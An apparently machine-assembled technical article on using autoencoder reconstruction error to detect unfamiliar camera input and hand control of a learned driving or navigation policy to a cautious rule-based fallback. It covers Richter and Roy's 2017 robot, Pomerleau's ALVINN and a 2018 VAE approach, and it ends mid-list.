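# Novelty Detection with Autoencoders as a Trigger for Handing Control from a Learned Driving Policy to a Safe Fallback

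## Why a learned driving policy needs a way to notice unfamiliar input

Novelty detection is a safety technique for vehicles driven by a neural network. A second model runs alongside the driving network and scores how much the current camera image differs from the training data. When the score gets too high, control passes to a simpler, rule-based behaviour, such as slowing down and keeping clear of obstacles. The second model is often an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. A poor rebuild suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Charles Richter and Nicholas Roy combined these parts on a small robot car in 2017.

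A learned driving policy is a neural network that maps sensor input to steering, speed or a planned path. Its developers adjust the network until its output matches what human drivers did in recordings, rather than writing rules for situations such as junctions. The network can drive very well on roads like those in the recordings, but it may fail on other roads, and its output gives no warning when it does.

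Testing before release has limits. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), most public papers on end-to-end driving networks report better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees, and a practical system will probably need something that monitors or constrains the network on the road. A runtime monitor is a component that checks, while the vehicle drives, whether the policy should be trusted. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) covers several designs, including monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted motion of other road users. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer in the company's robotaxis that tests every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law. A novelty detector checks the input rather than the path, and measures whether the training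 data gave the policy much basis for planning from that input.

### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest kind of driving policy maps one camera image to a steering angle and a throttle setting. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained networks of this kind that take a single colour frame from a front camera. Training minimises a weighted sum of two squared errors, which compare the predicted steering and throttle with the recorded values. Engineers call such a policy end-to-end because one trained model converts pixels directly to controls.

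Larger policies take in a little more. The one in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open release from a research lab, receives the current front-camera frame, the one from a second earlier and the vehicle's speed. It can also receive points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route. It outputs a planned path and was trained on about 1,800 hours of driving.

Either network will return a command for any image, because it runs the same multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps on the pixel values whatever they show. A country road, a kitchen and random static each produce a steering angle in the same format. A plain steering output doesn't include a measure of confidence, so "four degrees left" looks the same whether the image shows a kitchen or a road.

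Training does not correct a driving network's output for images unlike any in its training data. With squared error, the best possible output for an image *x* is the average of the recorded commands for images like *x*. If the training data contain no such images, the error is the same whatever the network outputs for *x*. The command then depends on the network's architecture and on how its fit to the familiar images happens to extend beyond them, and it is sometimes acceptable.

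A classifier's confidence can rise as its input gets stranger. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed this for classifiers built from ReLU units, a very common type. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear formula in each. An input that moves ever further in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where the class scores change in proportion to distance. The top class's lead then almost always grows without limit, and its stated probability approaches 100%.

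The argument concerns classifiers, so it does not carry over directly to a network that outputs a steering angle. Camera images also cannot lie arbitrarily far from the training data, because pixel values are bounded. Still, the result shows that a network cannot be assumed to become uncertain when its input is unfamiliar, so designers have to build a mechanism for this.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent or rare in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples that cover the main driving cases.

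When a driving policy trained on daytime images is used at night, brightness and contrast change, but the road and the correct steering do not. The distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, has changed, while the relation between input and correct answer, *p(y|x)*, is the same. Hodge and colleagues call this a covariate shift.

A faulty camera has a similar effect. An out-of-focus lens or a loose mount produces blurred or shaking images that don't match the training data, even when the street itself does.

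An unfamiliar road layout may change the correct action as well as the image. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain. Much of what its camera records may look ordinary, but the car now has to drive on the left. A detector that scores only the image's appearance could miss this. *The Constant Eye* (2026) separates appearance from road geometry for a related reason. Rainy test drives often come from different places too, so nobody can tell whether the rain or the roads caused a failure.

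Mallak and Maalouf tried to separate the effects of such factors in a simulator built from real recordings. They let the policy's own commands move the vehicle and changed one condition at a time. Switching from day to night and switching from rural to urban roads each cut performance by about 31%, while moderate rain cut it by only about 7%. Policies trained from scratch fell below 50% success once three conditions changed together.

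The same experiments give the best reason not to overstate the problem. When Mallak and Maalouf fed the policy image features from large models pretrained on general image collections, success stayed above 85% even under three simultaneous changes. The most robust version took more than two seconds per image, too slow for a moving car, but lighter ones ran in well under a tenth of a second. Better features clearly reduce the problem, but the policy still fails on a fair share of unfamiliar roads without indicating which ones.

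*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short simulated routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic but differ in one thing, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models lost 22.8% of their success rate on average when that one thing changed. In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models fell from a score of around 100 to zero there. One of them adjusted its planned path to follow the printed road. Another drove into the wall even though it had lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance directly.

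Perception errors alone do not explain these results. One of the seven models receives the true positions of all objects from the simulator, and its success rate still dropped from 85% to 58%. A rule-based planner with the same information went from 97% to 95.3%. The comparison seems to favor a rule-based fallback, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the planner to cover the new scenarios and it never had to interpret sensor data.

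Developers collect more data to fill gaps in their training sets, but this has limits. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) lists time, cost and ethics. Developers cannot, for example, stage thousands of near-collisions with real pedestrians.

### Public roads in 2026

Vehicles in commercial service also still mishandle unusual road conditions. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reported to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the vehicle detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, kept them away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA noted in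 its reply that the final remedy was still under development.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles and describes 13 events involving construction zones in April and May. In Phoenix, vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo said the vehicles had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. By the end of June it had updated the software on every affected vehicle.

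*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents after the update, between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles, although it had no final fix ready.

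The two NHTSA filings show that a large, experienced operator keeps meeting conditions its vehicles handle badly, sometimes after a repair aimed at those conditions. They bear on novelty detection only indirectly, because they do not describe the monitors inside the vehicles or establish that the scenes were rare in the training data. In the flood case, the vehicle detected the hazard but still responded wrongly, so an alarm is useful only if the vehicle then behaves safely.

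### Noise, model uncertainty and unfamiliar input

People often use "the network is uncertain" for several conditions that call for different remedies.

Suppose two drivers reach the same fork in the same light, and one goes left and the other right. The recordings then contain two correct answers for nearly the same image. For a network that receives only the image, this variation is noise that more recordings of forks will not remove. KE:SAI describes how a network trained with a simple regression error averages the answers, which produces a path between the lanes. The network therefore gives a bad command even though the input is entirely familiar.

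Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which model fits the data. If the recordings contain only a few minutes of snow, many different networks will fit the whole training set about equally well but disagree in snow. More snow recordings would reduce this disagreement. Ensembles (several networks trained for the same task) and Monte Carlo dropout (repeated runs of one network with random units switched off) are two common ways to estimate it.

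Whether an input is out-of-distribution depends only on the input and the training data. Model uncertainty should be high for such an input, but an estimate of it may be low, and the policy may still happen to give the right command. A novelty detector is designed to measure the unfamiliarity directly.

A novelty detector can miss errors on familiar input, as an example from Hodge and colleagues shows. Their example is a system that reads traffic signs in a car designed for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign lies inside them but appears in only a handful of training images. A third sign appears in the training data, but the network failed to learn it. A novelty detector may flag the first two signs. It will miss the error on the third, because that sign is familiar by any comparison with the training images.

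### From image to fallback and back

The whole arrangement is a loop that repeats with every camera image:

1. The camera delivers an image *x*.
2. The learned policy computes a command or a path from *x*.
3. The novelty detector computes a score *s(x)* from the same image. A higher score means less resemblance to the training data.
4. The monitor compares *s(x)* with a threshold *τ* that engineers chose beforehand.
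5. If *s(x)* is at or below *τ*, the policy's command goes to the steering and brakes. If it is above *τ*, a switch gives control to the fallback behaviour.
6. The fallback drives by fixed rules. It may brake to a stop, or choose among motion primitives, which are short precomputed manoeuvres such as an arc at constant speed.
7. When the scores have come down again, the policy takes over.

Hodge and colleagues call a separate detector of this kind a "wrapper", meaning a second algorithm around the driving model. The alternative is a "filter", which uses the driving model's internal features. A filter saves computing time because only one model has to run, but its quality depends on the quality of the policy it is supposed to check. A wrapper needs extra computation but works independently of the policy.

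The comparison in step 4 can produce two kinds of error. A missed novelty is an out-of-distribution input whose score stays below the threshold. A false alarm is a score above the threshold on an input that the policy would have handled well. Because false alarms are defined by how the policy would have driven, and not by whether the input is novel, an alarm for a strange but harmless scene is a false alarm even when the detector is right that the scene is novel.

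Harmless novelty is common enough that Gerstenecker and colleagues gave it its own category. The car should keep driving in these scenes, which include a construction cone in the neighbouring lane or pedestrians standing safely on the pavement.

If the detector misses an unfamiliar input, the policy keeps driving in the situations its training prepared it for least. Often nothing goes wrong, because many unfamiliar scenes call for ordinary driving, but the vehicle can also hit the printed wall at full speed.

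The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback and on where the car is. Needless braking wastes a few seconds on an empty street but risks a collision from behind on a freeway. A car that stops completely can block the road for everyone else, and CBS News lists robotaxis that shut down during a San Francisco power outage among Waymo's problems. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 scores an hour, so a detector that is wrong on one familiar image in a thousand would raise about 36 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving if each score could trigger an alarm on its own. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more unfamiliar images through.

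## The 2017 robot car that joined a learned policy, an autoencoder and a safe planner

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes a small robot that scored the novelty of its camera images to decide when to switch to a safe fallback. The robot had to drive quickly through places it had no map of. In familiar kinds of places it drove 50% faster than a cautious planner that used no learning, and in unfamiliar ones it returned to cautious driving.

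This robot's network predicts how likely a manoeuvre is to end in a collision, and a conventional planner weighs that risk against the time saved, so the learned part does less than an end-to-end policy. The planner comes from two earlier papers by the same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Those papers used a laser scanner instead of a camera.

### Why a cautious robot is slow

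Suppose a robot car approaches a blind corner in a corridor. Its laser scanner has mapped the corridor up to the corner but nothing beyond it. A cautious planner treats every unmapped spot as a possible obstacle, so it keeps the car slow enough to stop within the mapped space. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 1.6 metres to stop from 4 m/s but only 10 centimetres from 1 m/s.

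In an example from *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy, 2015), this rule slows the car from 4 m/s to 1 m/s at the corner, while the paper's learned planner takes the corner at 6 m/s. Slowing down protects the car from a wall just out of sight, but corridors usually continue round the corner, and a planner with data on many corridors can use that.

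Richter, Ware and Roy (2014) made the group's first attempt in *High-Speed Autonomous Navigation of Unknown Environments using Learned Probabilities of Collision*. They sent a simulated car towards its goal 250 times with no caution and recorded which runs ended in a crash. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The five measurements were the distances to the nearest obstacle and to the edge of the mapped area, the car's speed towards each, and its overall speed.

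On the map that supplied the training data, the learned planner took an average of 9.1 seconds to reach the goal, 39% less time than the cautious planner's 14.9 seconds. On three other maps, it took 19% to 26% less time. The learned planner drove farther every time because it swung wide around corners, which let the scanner see more of the space ahead. A greedy planner that treated all unseen space as free succeeded in only 12% to 46% of its runs, depending on the map.

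Like a ReLU classifier, logistic regression usually produces probabilities closer to 0 or 1 as inputs move farther from the training data. A model trained on corridors could therefore predict almost no risk for moving through a forest at full speed. The 2015 planner addresses this problem.

### How the planner compares manoeuvres

The 2015 planner has a library of motion primitives, each two metres long, which cover the curves and speeds the car can manage. It discards those that would hit an obstacle already on the map. For each remaining primitive *a* it computes a cost:

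cost(*a*) = *T(a)* + *h(a)* + *J* · *p(a)*

*T(a)* is the time the primitive takes. *h(a)* is a rough estimate of the time from the end of the primitive to the goal. It comes from a shortest-path search that treats unseen space as free and assumes the car keeps its speed. *p(a)* is the probability that the primitive will leave the car unable to avoid a collision, and *J* is the penalty for a collision. The car starts on the primitive with the lowest score and recalculates as new sensor data arrive.

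For example, one primitive might reach the goal in six seconds without risk, and another in three seconds with a 5% risk of collision. If *J* is 20, the fast one's total is 3 + 1 = 4, which is lower than the slow one's 6, so the planner selects the fast one. If *J* is 100, the fast one's total rises to 3 + 5 = 8, and the planner selects the slow one.

The probability *p(a)* covers what happens after the primitive ends, because the planner has already checked the primitive itself against the map. For example, a car that enters a hairpin bend at 8 m/s may have two free metres ahead and still be unable to make the turn.

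Richter and colleagues produced training examples for this probability in simulation. They placed the car at a random position in a complete map, simulated its scanner reading there and picked a primitive at random. A search program with access to the complete map then looked for a collision-free path of three more primitives (six metres) from the end of the first. They labelled the example "non-collision" if the program found a path and "collision" if it did not. A typical data set held 50,000 examples.

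### A collision model that returns to its prior

To predict the risk of a new manoeuvre, the 2015 model compares it with the stored examples. Every manoeuvre is a point described by four measurements: the distance to the nearest known obstacle, the average open range ahead, the length of the free straight path and the speed at the end. Each stored example gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the new point and reaches zero beyond a certain distance. The sum of these weights, *N*, is the effective number of similar examples. *C* is the part of that sum that belongs to collisions. The predicted probability is

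*p* = (*α* + *C*) / (*α* + *β* + *N*)

The numbers *α* and *β* act as counts of imaginary examples, *α* collisions and *β* non-collisions. They form the prior, the model's prediction before it has seen any data. In the 2015 experiments they added up to five.

The prior contains the cautious planner's rule. If the car has enough free space to stop, *α* and the prior probability of collision are both zero. Otherwise, the prior probability is positive.

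Suppose the car cannot stop within the visible space and the prior has *α* = 4 and *β* = 1, a prior collision risk of 80%. In a familiar corridor, with 100 effective examples, two of which ended in collisions, the predicted risk is (4 + 2) / (5 + 100), or about 6%. The data outweigh the prior, and the car can go fast. In a forest, with 0.1 effective examples and no collisions, the predicted risk is 4 / 5.1, or about 78%. With a large enough penalty *J*, the planner then chooses a manoeuvre from which the car can stop.

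One formula therefore handles both the detection and the handover. *N* is an inverse measure of novelty. It was typically 100 or more in surroundings like the training map and far below one in fundamentally different ones. The handover is gradual because the influence of the data fades as *N* falls.

To test the model, Richter and colleagues simulated maps that mixed corridors with forest and gave the planner examples from corridors only. The car reached its goal in all 25 trials with the prior, but in only three (12%) without it. The crashes happened because the model, with neither data nor a useful prior, gave every manoeuvre a 50% risk. The penalty was therefore the same for all of them, and the planner chose the fastest.

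This is good evidence that the prior helps, though 25 straight successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 11%. The simulated forest was also fairly open, averaging one tree per 20 square metres.

In simulated corridors like those in its training data, the planner drove about 80% faster than the cautious one without crashing, once the collision penalty *J* was high enough. With a very low penalty, every version, including one that used the prior alone, crashed in every trial. The planner applies the stopping rule through this penalty, so the protection the rule gives depends on how high the engineers set *J*.

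The group also drove a real radio-controlled car using collision data from simulated corridors. The car completed a winding path through a laboratory in 11.5 seconds, compared with 23.7 seconds for the cautious planner. In a large MIT building, *N* was around 100 in the corridors and fell to zero in the open areas between them, where the car relied on the prior to cross safely.

### Why camera images needed a separate detector

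The four measurements were also the model's main limitation, as Richter and colleagues acknowledged. An engineer has to devise and code each one. The method also assumes that nothing else about a place affects collision risk, so the model can't distinguish two places that produce the same four numbers. A corridor with a wet floor gives the same laser distances as a dry one, so the model would count it as familiar even though the car needs more room to brake.

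Richter's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, uses a deep neural network to adapt the earlier collision prediction to raw camera images. Richter's main reason for using a camera is that appearance carries information well beyond the range at which a robot can reliably measure the shape of its surroundings. For instance, a row of doors far down a hall suggests that the hall continues.

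Replacing the 2015 formula with a neural network removes *N*, the count of similar examples. The formula uses its stored examples at every prediction, so this count is always available. The network uses its examples only during training, to adjust its weights, and outputs a collision probability without a count.

Computing *N* directly from pixels would not help much. Even a grey image of 60 by 40 pixels has 2,400 dimensions, and 50,000 examples cover that space very thinly. Pixel differences are also a poor measure of how alike two scenes are, because turning the camera slightly changes almost every pixel, while a chair leg in the car's path changes only a few. Nearly every new image would count as novel with a narrow weighting, and hardly any would with a wide one.

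Richter and Roy used an autoencoder to detect novel images, partly because they doubted that ensembles, bootstrap or dropout would give accurate uncertainty estimates for very unusual inputs. They compared the reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between an image and its rebuilt version, with a fixed threshold. The basic test dates from the 1990s, but using it to switch between a deep network and a safe planner on a moving robot was new.

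### One decision from image to manoeuvre

Because the image-based system adapts the earlier collision prediction, the 2015 cost formula is a convenient way to follow a single decision:

1. The camera delivers an image, and the planner takes from its library the primitives that do not hit a known obstacle.
2. The neural network predicts a collision probability *p(a)* for each of these primitives.
3. The autoencoder rebuilds the image and compares the reconstruction error with the threshold.
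4. If the error is below the threshold, the planner keeps the network's predictions. If it is above, the planner replaces them with the prior, which favours manoeuvres that leave the car room to stop.
5. The planner computes each primitive's cost, and the car starts on the cheapest one.

An alarm changes only the collision probabilities. The goal, the primitives and the cost formula stay the same, so the car keeps heading for its destination at a lower speed. If the learned system is 50% faster than the cautious one, a false alarm cuts the car's speed by a third for as long as it lasts. An indoor robot with no traffic behind it can tolerate quite a few of these slowdowns.

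The new arrangement also loses the 2015 model's gradual shift of weight from data to prior. A threshold classifies each image as either familiar or novel, so an image just under it is treated the same as a perfectly familiar one.

Scoring only the image also leaves out the car's speed. In 2015 speed was one of the four measurements, so the same spot in a corridor could be familiar at 2 m/s and unfamiliar at 8 m/s. An image-only autoencoder gives the same score at both speeds. If the training data contain many images of a place but few fast manoeuvres there, the detector raises no alarm at high speed, and the planner relies on a prediction supported by little data.

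### How new places become familiar

Richter and Roy also use the cautious fallback to collect training data safely in places where the network is not yet reliable. According to Richter, the robot can start with no training. Every image is then novel, so the robot drives like the cautious planner everywhere while recording what it encounters. After retraining, it recognises those surroundings and can drive faster there.

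The labelling is self-supervised, so the labels come from the robot's own data and nobody has to mark images by hand. The 2015 labelling procedure suggests why this is feasible. It needed a complete map to check whether a manoeuvre would have left the car with a way out. A simulator has that map from the start, and a real robot has a good part of it after driving through a place. The robot can then label an image taken before a corner using what it later found behind the corner.

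This kind of labelling also fills a gap in the data. A robot that drives cautiously in new places never takes a corner there at 6 m/s, so it has no direct experience of whether that would be safe. A search through the finished map can label manoeuvres the car never made as safe or unsafe, so the network can learn about fast driving from data collected on slow drives. The labels are only as accurate as the map and the model of how the car brakes and steers.

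Retraining has to improve both networks together. An autoencoder may learn to rebuild images of a new building well after a short visit, while the collision network needs many more examples to judge the risks there. The alarms would then stop before the collision network was reliable in that building. This can't happen in the same way with the 2015 formula, because it uses the same examples to measure how familiar a place is and to make the prediction.

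### Deployment "in arbitrary environments"

Richter and Roy conclude that they can deploy the system "in arbitrary environments, without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". They reason that the robot uses the network only where it has relevant training and is as safe as the cautious planner everywhere else. The design goal is sensible, and the speed gain in familiar places is a real benefit. But the safety claim holds only under several assumptions, which are not tested by the 50% figure.

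The autoencoder must detect every kind of novelty that matters, but later work proved that autoencoders can reconstruct some inputs they were never trained on. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019), which cites the 2017 paper, keeps the autoencoder but adds a first step that picks out the visually important parts of the image. It reports better results than earlier methods on images for self-driving cars.

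The autoencoder raises no alarm when the collision network is wrong about an ordinary corridor, so the network must also predict well on familiar images. According to *Fare* (2025), end-to-end navigation policies trained on demonstrations still give no warning before they fail. The paper proposes an addition to make these policies resilient to failure, and it cites earlier work that combined novelty detection with records of when people had to intervene. Such records can capture failures on ordinary images.

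Switching to the simpler, cautious planner removes the network's errors, but the robot still depends on its sensors. The 2015 version of the planner assumes a noise-free laser scanner, exact knowledge of the car's position and a map that does not change. A scanner that measures in a single horizontal plane can miss a table top above that plane or a staircase leading down. A person who steps into the free space can leave the car too little distance to stop.

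The assumption about timing is the most interesting because it follows from how the learned planner gains speed. The planner is faster than the cautious one because it enters unseen space too fast to stop within the space it has seen. In the simulated corridors of 2015, it exceeded that limit by 5.75 metres on average. Suppose such a car rounds a corner at 6 m/s and the camera image becomes novel only then. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², the car needs 3.6 metres to stop. If the obstacle is three metres away, the car will hit it even if the alarm and the stopping rule both work correctly.

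The car did not crash in any of the mixed corridor and forest trials, which included transitions from familiar to unfamiliar surroundings, so a late handover does not always cause a crash. Still, those trials were run in a simulator, with laser measurements and a gradual handover. A stronger guarantee would require the planner to keep a safe stop available even while it relies on the network, which would sacrifice much of the speed the network was meant to provide.

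## Turning reconstruction error into a novelty score

Several metrics measure how much an autoencoder's reconstruction differs from the original image, and they can rank the same two reconstructions differently.

### Training an autoencoder

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an image of, say, 2,400 pixel values into a much shorter list of numbers, called the code. The decoder turns the code back into 2,400 pixel values. The code sits in a narrow middle layer, and the space of possible codes is the latent space. Training repeats a short cycle:

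1. The encoder and decoder process a training image *x* and produce a copy *x̂*.
2. The training program computes the error, usually the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* averaged over the pixels.
3. It calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. It moves on to other images, and stops when the error on images kept out of training no longer falls.

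Developers can train the autoencoder without labels or examples of unfamiliar input, because the target output for each image is the image itself. They must use the driving policy's own training images, since otherwise the score measures distance from data the policy didn't learn from.

If the middle layer were as wide as the image, the network could copy every pixel through and rebuild any image. A narrow layer forces it to rely on regularities in the training images. Suppose every training image has two equally bright pixels, as in (0.2, 0.2) or (0.7, 0.7). One number is enough to describe such an image, so an autoencoder with a one-number code can learn to rebuild all of them. Because its two output pixels are always equal, a simple linear autoencoder trained on these images would rebuild (0.2, 0.8) as (0.5, 0.5), which is wrong by 0.3 at each pixel.

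Road images have similar regularities on a larger scale. Lane edges, for example, are continuous and converge towards the horizon. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, cites Baldi and Hornik's proof that training an autoencoder with *N* linear units in its middle layer makes those units represent the *N* principal components of the training images. These are the directions in which the images vary most. The autoencoder's output is then the closest match to the input image that can be built from those *N* directions, and the reconstruction error measures the remaining difference. For nonlinear networks, this result is only a guide.

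The right code width is a compromise between reconstructing familiar images well and detecting anomalies. In *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) trained 12 variational autoencoders (VAEs), which encode each image as a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, on brain scans of healthy people. The models differed in the width of the code and in how strongly training confined the codes to a compact region. The less constrained models reconstructed healthy scans better but were worse at locating simulated signs of Alzheimer's disease. A developer who picks the autoencoder with the lowest error on familiar images may thus pick a poor detector.

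It is less clear that this matters for a car, where a driving monitor needs only one score per image. When Senellart and colleagues used one score per scan to separate real patients from healthy people, the models they compared did about equally well.

### Mean squared error

The basic novelty score is the error from step 2, computed on a new image with *n* pixel values:

*s(x)* = (1/*n*) · Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̂ᵢ*)²

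Reconstruction error is the most common way to score novelty with an autoencoder, according to *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025), a paper on robot planning. Richter and Roy's detector used it. Computing it takes one pass through the network and a subtraction, which helps to explain why Hodge and colleagues still found many run-time monitors based on autoencoder reconstruction in their 2025 review.

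The score has no natural scale. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar input in reinforcement learning, warns against treating it as a calibrated probability that something is abnormal. An error of 0.02 means nothing until an engineer knows what errors familiar images produce, and those errors vary a lot. *ARES* (2022) trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits and found large differences in error between kinds of digit, although all of them were in the training data. A leafy street has far more detail than a tunnel, so an autoencoder will probably reconstruct it less well, however many leafy streets it has seen. A strange object in a tunnel could then score lower than an ordinary row of trees.

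Mean squared error also ignores where in the image the errors are and what they mean. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a copy that is too bright by 0.1 everywhere scores 0.01. If the copy is perfect except for a missing pedestrian who covers 1% of the pixels, and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.5, the score is 0.0025, so the dangerous error scores only a quarter as high as the harmless one.

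### Pomerleau's steering network

Dean Pomerleau used reconstruction error to judge a driving network a quarter of a century before Richter and Roy. The network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It took a 30-by-32-pixel image as input and fed all 960 values into a middle layer of four units. These connected to 30 output units, each representing a steering direction between sharp left and sharp right.

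In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau added 960 outputs to the network, one for each input pixel, and trained it to steer and reconstruct its input at the same time. The training data was several hundred images, collected in about three minutes while a person drove a quarter to half a mile of road.

The same four units supplied both the steering and the rebuilt image. If they represented the road ahead badly, both outputs were likely to be poor, which is a good reason to expect steering error and reconstruction error to rise together. Richter and Roy's system lacks this link because its autoencoder and collision network are separate.

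Pomerleau did not use a pixel-by-pixel distance as the score. The input and the rebuilt image could differ in average brightness and contrast even on a familiar road, and such a distance counts those differences as errors. The score instead uses the correlation between the input image *I* and the rebuilt image *R*:

*ρ(I, R)* = (mean(*I·R*) − mean(*I*) · mean(*R*)) / (*σ(I)* · *σ(R)*)

Here *I·R* is the pixel-by-pixel product of the two images, and *σ* is the standard deviation of an image's pixel values. The correlation is 1 when the two images have the same pattern of light and dark, 0 when the patterns have no linear relation, and −1 when one is the negative of the other. The reconstruction error is 1 − *ρ*, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

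Two copies of a four-pixel image, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), show how this differs from mean squared error. One copy is brighter by 0.1 at every pixel. The other has the same average brightness as the original but flattens the smooth ramp into two steps.

| Rebuilt copy | Mean squared error | Correlation | 1 − correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.02 | about 0.89 | about 0.11 |

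For the second copy, the mean of the products is 0.27 and the product of the means is 0.25. The standard deviations are about 0.224 and 0.1, so the correlation is 0.02 / 0.0224, or about 0.89.

Correlation gives the brighter copy a perfect score. This is useful if a cloud has just passed over the sun, but if a failing camera produces a picture that is too dark, a copy with normal brightness and the same pattern would raise no alarm. A completely black frame has a standard deviation of zero, so the correlation is undefined and the software needs a separate rule for that case. Like mean squared error, correlation does not weight pixels by how much they matter for driving.

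### How well the 1992 score tracked steering errors

Pomerleau tested the network on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane road, like the training road, and became a two-lane street after an intersection. At each point, the steering error was the difference between the curvature the network chose and the curvature a human driver chose. Along the stretch, steering error and reconstruction error rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.92. (This figure compares two curves over a drive, whereas *ρ* compares two images.)

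The result is striking, but it comes from one short road with one big change. Both errors were low on the single-lane part and high around the intersection and on the two-lane part, so much of the 0.92 probably reflects that change. It is weaker evidence of whether the score can pick out the worse moments on a familiar road.

Pomerleau also tried two other methods on the same stretch. One rebuilt the image without extra outputs by running the middle layer's activity backwards through the input weights. The reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.76 with the steering error. One of its peaks came at a left turn sharper than most in the training data, although the network steered through it correctly.

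The other method checked, without rebuilding the image, whether the 30 steering outputs formed the single clean peak that the network had learned to produce. It scored 0.90 on the network where reconstruction scored 0.92, so most of the benefit was available from the steering outputs alone. Pomerleau justified reconstruction by pointing to situations where the network steers confidently through something new. In one example, a network trained on artificial roads with unbroken lane lines received an image with a gap in the right-hand line, which can mark an exit ramp. The network still produced a confident steering output, but the rebuilt image filled in the gap, so subtracting one image from the other showed where the road was unusual.

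The output check can overestimate the network's reliability in a new situation, while reconstruction can underestimate it when the new feature is irrelevant to driving. Pomerleau suggested combining the two checks.

### What the score did on the road

The test vehicle, a converted Chevrolet van called Navlab, used the reconstruction error in three ways. The simplest was speed control, where the van drove faster the better the network reconstructed its input. This gradual response is closer to the changing weight of the data in the 2015 planner than to Richter and Roy's threshold.

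The score was also useful when novelty was expected, because it helped the van find its position on a rough map. If the map showed an intersection ahead and the error then rose sharply, the van had probably reached it.

The third use of reconstruction error was to choose between networks. Pomerleau trained one network on single-lane roads and another on two-lane roads. Each had a low reconstruction error on its own kind of road and a high one on the other. The van ran several networks in parallel and used the steering output of the one with the lowest error. This let it drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

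Each network's reconstruction error is also useful without a comparison between networks. If every network reconstructs the image badly, none of them suits the road. Pomerleau proposed this as a sign that the system needed to train another network. In a vehicle with a rule-based fallback, it would be the signal to hand over control.

### Dividing the error by its spread

*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) again combines steering and reconstruction in one network, this time a VAE. The network encodes a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, or 39,600 numbers, in 25 latent variables. For each variable, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the decoder rebuilds the image from one value drawn at random from each curve.

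One of the 25 variables is trained to match the curvature of the path the human driver took, so it serves as the steering command. The other 24 can represent whatever helps rebuild the image. When Amini and colleagues changed one variable at a time and looked at the decoded images, they found variables that altered the lane markings, the surrounding vehicles or the weather.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

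total = 0.033 · steering loss + 0.1 · reconstruction loss + 0.001 · latent loss

The steering loss is the squared error in curvature, and the reconstruction loss is the absolute difference between the image and its reconstruction. The latent loss grows as the 25 normal distributions move away from mean 0 and variance 1. It keeps the codes of familiar images in a compact region.

The novelty score then takes five steps:

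1. The encoder processes the image once and outputs the 25 means and variances.
2. The program draws a value for each latent variable and decodes the result into an image. It does this 20 times.
3. For each pixel *p*, it computes the mean and the variance of the 20 decoded values.
4. It divides the absolute difference between the real pixel and the mean by the standard deviation.
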